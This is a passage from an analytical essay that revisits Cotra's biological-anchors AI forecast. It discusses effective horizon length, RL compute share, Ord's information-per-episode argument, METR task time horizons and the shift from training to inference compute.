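The episodes are equally long in every row, so the training compute depends on how many the model needs. As long as episodes are a tiny fraction of all data points, the average horizon in tokens is one plus the ratio of RL tokens to pretraining tokens. A developer who uses as many tokens for RL as for pretraining raises the average horizon from one token to two. RL would have to use about 3,000 times as many tokens as pretraining for the average horizon to reach even the bottom of Cotra's medium range.

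In the last row, about 1% of the data points are long. When Cotra began her investigation, her strongest intuition was that roughly 1% or 10% of the data would have to be long-horizon. She also described a rival view, that a model learns most of the concepts it needs by predicting text and then needs only a little more training to apply them to long tasks. She ended up very uncertain which view was right.

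The best published figure is close to the first row. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. If RL and pretraining tokens require about the same compute, the average horizon was 1.04 tokens. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

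Those increases compare one model's RL with an earlier model's, so they don't give RL's share of the total. No leading developer appears to have published that share for a 2026 model. But if a developer started at DeepSeek's 3.75% and increased RL a hundredfold while keeping pretraining the same, RL would use almost four times as much compute as pretraining, and the average horizon would still be under two seconds.

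RL has made individual data points long without making training anywhere near as expensive as the medium- or long-horizon anchors implied. But this evidence comes from models that have not yet transformed the economy, and the abilities they still lack could be the ones that require a great many long episodes.

### Shortcuts that Cotra anticipated

Cotra listed ways to shorten horizons in 2020. The one most like current practice relies on the fact that people reach complicated decisions through a series of small inferences, which they can usually explain. Developers could train a model to make these small inferences, chain many of them together to solve a hard problem, then train the model to produce the chain's result directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. It searched through possible continuations to improve on its first guess at a move, then trained on the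 improved choice.

Today's reasoning models chain short steps together, and pretraining teaches them much of what they need to write each step. RL then reinforces the chains that reach correct answers. The resemblance is weaker at the last stage, distillation. Developers train models on written-out reasoning, but the models usually still reason at length when people use them, instead of answering immediately. Part of the compute for a long problem therefore moves from training to use.

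Researchers have also automated another of her suggestions, rewarding promising intermediate steps. A program scores each step of a solution, so the model gets feedback before the final result. As *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out, scoring only the final result takes little computation but gives a weak signal, while using a second model to judge the intermediate steps adds computation.

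Some long-horizon skills may need little or no training on long episodes. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on longer and longer sums would eventually learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to sums much longer than those it had seen. OpenAI's Dota system reached a high level of play with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. In other cases, a model may act only briefly and then wait for the consequences, and simulating the consequences should take much less computation than running the model.

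Cotra thought researchers would need considerable infrastructure and experience to exploit these shortcuts. She found it more plausible that they could cut horizons to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. If RL's share is anywhere near the figures above, developers were already training models with much shorter average horizons by 2025.

A small-scale experiment supports the idea that RL builds on what models learn in pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess because systematically varying both pretraining and RL would be too expensive with the largest language models. Its models were pretrained on moves from human games, trained to imitate synthetic examples of reasoning, and then trained with RL. For a fixed compute budget, a model's performance after pretraining helped predict its performance after RL. But chess is a narrow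 test, and its games are short compared with the projects a transformative model would have to manage.

### How much can a model learn from one score?

Ord objects that RL teaches a model very little for the computation it uses. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token early in pretraining. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits later, once the model can predict most of the text.

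A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit per episode, and only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, the score provides about 0.08 bits because the result is rarely a surprise. One bit spread over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, and over a million tokens it is 0.000001. Ord concludes that moving to RL reduces the information available from a given amount of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, and that the gap will grow as developers train models on longer tasks.

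Nearly all of this gap comes from episode length. Pretraining provides 3 to 16 bits per data point and RL provides up to one, which is not a large difference by the standards of this forecast. Ord's argument is therefore mostly the long-horizon problem expressed in bits, and its effect on total training compute again depends on how many episodes a model needs.

He also warns against reading too much into the calculation, which gives only the maximum a model could learn. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit. A bit about whether the model completed its task is nearly always useful for that task, while much of the information in internet text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of very little use.

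In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to RL compute from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models. By his estimate, developers must increase RL compute 10,000-fold to get the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much computation to answer. Large increases were affordable while RL was a few per cent of the training budget. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total training cost by 5.5.

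Low information per FLOP alone does not explain these poor returns. If RL needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining at every stage, each further tenfold increase would still bring the same improvement, but from a worse starting point. Returns would diminish faster only if the information per FLOP fell during training, which could happen if developers kept moving to longer tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a different limit. The results of long RL runs were predictable from their early stages, but performance levelled off at a ceiling that varied with the training method.

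Progress in 2025 is consistent with modest returns to scaling up RL. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that a great expansion of RL would bring very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks whose results are easy to check. By August he judged that progress had been somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. He wrote this before most of the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

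Ord thinks RL has succeeded by teaching narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari-playing system would use what it learned from one game to play others, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning the next. Ord expects RL to bring fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did, since pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. If he is right, RL could produce a model that automates AI research but is much less capable elsewhere. Such a model would meet the standard Cotra set in 2022 but not the one she set in 2020.

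### Two quantities called "horizon"

METR's task time horizon measures what a trained model can do, while effective horizon length describes the training. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. By Ord's estimates, a software task that takes a person an hour and a half may take a model four subjective days, and training that includes such tasks can still have an average horizon of less than a second.

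Cotra has repeatedly underestimated the task time horizon. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks. In March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Even if Anthropic had used ten times as many tokens for RL as for pretraining, the formula would give Opus 4.6 an effective horizon length of about four seconds.

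Cotra's account of how models might handle very long projects also helps explain why their training need not be long. She observed that few tasks are long in themselves. A school mathematics test with a hundred questions is a hundred short tasks, and a month-long software project divides into pieces that different people can work on at once. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, teams of them might make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project into self-contained pieces might take two months.

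Under the "seconds" anchor, a brain-sized model would be transformative even if most of its training data points lasted only seconds. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective treats success on longer tasks as ruling out this anchor, but the anchor does not imply that the model could perform only tasks lasting seconds. If mostly short-horizon training produced models that can complete tasks lasting hours, their success is evidence for the anchor.

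If a developer used the amount of compute an estimate specifies without producing transformative AI, that would be evidence against the estimate. At the growth rate in Alexander's audit, effective compute reaches the GPT-N figure of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP around 2026 and the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP around 2028. The GPT-N figure is only a central estimate in a range of several orders of magnitude, so passing it without transformative AI would make GPT-N less likely but would not rule it out.

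## Does training compute still track capability when models think longer?

That test assumes that effective compute determines how capable a model is. In Cotra's framework, training fixes each model at one level of capability. F sets the number of operations per subjective second, but the formula doesn't set how many subjective seconds a model spends on a task. A reasoning model can spend few or many, and its results change accordingly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need two points on a graph of capability against training compute, because it scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, when it reasoned before answering, and 41 when it didn't.

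### How much can inference replace training?

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* isolates the effect of inference compute in one experiment. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra competition mathematics problems to solve without a chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a model reasons. Astra solved 77% of them. The researchers then padded the prompts with counting numbers, which carry no information but give the model more tokens to compute on. Adding 100 tokens raised the score by 9.5 percentage points and adding 500 raised it by 12.4, but 1,000 did no better than 500. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had solved 39% without padding, so 500 extra tokens helped about a third as much as the change of model.

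Ord's comparison of inference with RL suggests that, if the relation is steady, ten times the inference compute improves performance roughly as much as a hundred times the RL compute. How much that RL increase adds to total training compute depends on how much RL the developer already does. DeepSeek's RL used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. From that level, a hundredfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 4.6, and a second hundredfold increase multiplies it by a further 79. Forecasters therefore can't convert inference compute into training compute with one fixed factor.

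A developer pays for training once but for inference on every task. This recurring cost hardly matters for a single valuable result, such as a proof, but it matters a great deal for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, because copies of the model would have to work throughout the economy for less than human workers cost.

### Better models from smaller training runs

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. GPT-5 still did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which includes RL. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning methods let a model reach the same performance with about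 a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, spending falls from $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to $20 million and $2 million, about a ninefold reduction in the total. The tenfold estimate comes from limited data, varies by benchmark, and leaves out the cost of longer answers.

Extra pretraining still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much improvement to expect. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other, so their training methods had little time to improve. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and performed at least as well as the Llama trend predicts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on the earlier GPT trend,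 but OpenAI had found something better to spend money on.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 did. Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Cotra's formula leaves out the search for a good way to train a model, although she had faulted the forecasters of the 1990s for leaving out the search for a program that works like a brain. Developers may also train a small model on text that a larger one wrote, and it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count.

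Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. They could do that without adding much to total training compute only while post-training was a small part of it, and Epoch AI thought they could keep doing so for little more than a year.

A broader comparison of models from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the training compute needed for a given score fell much faster than threefold a year. For each of twelve levels on the Artificial Analysis index, the analyst tracked the least training compute any model had used so far to reach it. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold.

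These rates rest on thin data, with only two to eight models defining the trend at each level, and they range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The highest rate comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, and algorithms don't improve that much in a week. The comparison also scores reasoning models at their highest effort without counting inference compute, and it leaves out most post-training. The analyst's best guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

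Longer answers explain only part of the decline in training compute. Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart, and the newer one used about a tenth of the training compute. It beat the older model when it reasoned at length, but it generated so many more tokens that it cost more to run. But the two already performed about equally before post-training, so most of the tenfold reduction came from better pretraining.

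These rates describe how quickly developers catch up with a capability level that someone has already reached. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leading model's outputs, but the first developer of a transformative model could not. The ImageNet study behind Cotra's estimate also measured catching up. If the rate of 20 times a year applied to the frontier, the twelve-orders calculation would give a date around the end of 2026.

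### The faster rise in task length

The best-known sign of a change in 2024 is METR's task time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success on more than a hundred software tasks to the time each would take a human expert.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. Growth later sped up, and Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about 10 times a year. The latest update, from November, shows no slowdown. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months,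 also 10 times a year. Meanwhile, by Epoch AI's count, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute.

Measurements of the longest time horizons are the least certain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours, Cotra gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

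For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used longer tasks and some that call for judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgement. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

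Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's. It fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well the curves predicted later results. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted with RL. The analysis can't separate the effects of inference compute, RL and written reasoning because all three increased within a few months of each other.

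Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the trend carries over to ordinary work. He compared an extrapolated time horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, while his ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap shows that METR's tasks may be a poor guide to messier jobs, but not that METR measured those tasks wrongly, since the 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on a general capability index.

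### Does compute still drive the trend?

The strongest case for a continuing link comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They let Y be the task time horizon, C training compute and A the multiplier from better algorithms, and assumed that Y depends only on effective compute, A × C. Their estimates imply:

**Y ∝ (A × C)^0.45**

A tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. They also assumed that algorithms improve only as fast as developers can run experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, which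 would delay reaching a 50% success rate on one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033.

One test of the relation compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, although the time horizon rose less steeply at the highest levels of compute. The test supports the view that training compute predicts capability when developers hold everything else constant. Because none of these models reasons at length, it doesn't show whether the same is true of models that think for different lengths of time.

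The faster trend is a problem for this theory. Research compute and the time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so a time horizon growing tenfold a year would need research compute to grow about as fast. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by a factor of 1.8 between 2024 and 2025, so each dollar would have had to buy more than five times as much compute as the year before. Something else must have contributed. One candidate is AI systems that do research themselves, which Whitfill and colleagues had ruled out by assumption. METR's assessment of Anthropic points to that candidate, although METR has no decisive evidence for it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

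Two findings from developers support a continuing role for compute. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's internal trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

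Models' ability to do tasks without writing out their reasoning has grown quickly. GPT-5.5 could do tasks that take a person about 3 minutes, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra between 8 minutes and an hour. The upper figure is doubtful. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed it would score zero on all of them. A commenter saw no reason to expect zero and would say only that Astra's time horizon was probably above 8 minutes.

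With written reasoning, the same model has a time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks. The two figures come from different tasks, so they don't give an exact ratio. But they suggest that pretraining largely determines what a model can do without written reasoning, and that inference extends it. If so, training compute would still track capability among models that think for similar lengths of time.

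### Is the change of 2024 too small to matter?

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the change in 2024 was probably too small to show up over twelve orders of magnitude. We can test this with his own calculation. By the end of 2024, four and a half years after GPT-3, growth of 10.7 times a year had covered about 4.6 of the twelve orders. The table shows how long the remaining 7.4 would take. It counts the one-off jump as a tenfold gain in effective compute. If scores rise twice as fast, it assumes effective compute gains twice as many orders of magnitude a year.

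| What changed at the end of 2024 | Years needed from then | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 | 2032 |
| One-off jump | 6.2 | 2031 |
| Jump, and twice the pace for two years | 4.2 | 2029 |
| Jump, and twice the pace from then on | 3.1 | 2028 |
| Jump, and three times the pace from then on | 2.1 | 2027 |

Alexander is right about the jump, which saves only a year. He is also right that the change does little to explain why Cotra's median was some twenty years later than current forecasts. But a lasting change of pace cuts the remaining time by more than half, which is a large effect on a forecast made now. The last two rows probably overstate this effect, because they assume that progress on coding and mathematics carries over to everything a transformative model must do. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute.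 METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

Whether the faster pace will last depends partly on what kind of change long reasoning was. Yudkowsky had expected a new method that might not have the parameters Cotra was estimating. Reasoning models do have those parameters, because they are still large networks that developers pretrain on text. In that sense, long reasoning resembles the Transformer, a discrete invention that forecasters now count as algorithmic progress.

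If longer thinking is algorithmic progress, forecasters can enter it as a multiplier, perhaps the factor of ten that Epoch AI estimated. The multiplier should be similar across tasks and stop growing once every developer has adopted the method. Progress would then depend on compute again and slow when compute growth slows. If longer thinking is a new paradigm, no single multiplier will fit. Capability would keep rising quickly with little growth in training compute, and some tasks would remain beyond any affordable model that answers immediately.

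The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4.5's results and the link between pretraining and unwritten reasoning favour algorithmic progress, but the uneven gains across tasks and two years of faster growth fit a new paradigm better. Long reasoning also differs from the Transformer, which reduced the compute needed for training without making models write thousands of extra tokens per answer. Cotra's halving time does not account for the compute those tokens use.

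### What newer models keep and drop

Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE, a later model of the same kind, kept Cotra's brain-based training requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the two models changed the projection of how quickly developers approach it. Both divide AI research into tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. In both models, algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more tasks. With median settings, GATE projects AGI in 2034.

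The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, keeps effective compute but drops the brain anchors, because its developers think benchmark trends are now better evidence of how much compute AGI needs. They extrapolate METR's task time horizon to the length at which they guess AI could replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. The extrapolation allows for slower growth in compute and for AI that speeds up research. In December 2025 the model gave a median of 2032 for full automation of coding, several years later than their previous model, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. One developer gave a personal 80% range of 2027 to 2085.

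METR lets models reason at length, so its trend already includes the gains from inference compute. The forecasting model includes those gains but doesn't estimate them separately, so it can't show what would happen if developers stopped increasing inference budgets.

The developers also had no good way to choose the final time horizon, and doubted that any finite length was right. In 2026 they added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The other, which they trust most, is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

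In a simplified version of the speed-up method, one forecaster estimated that AI doubled engineers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. On these estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The starting speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Full automation would take 33 months from a starting speed-up of 1.2, and 13 months from 4.

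The model's website now shows progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute, partly because its developers increasingly doubt that a single figure for training compute determines what an AI system can do.
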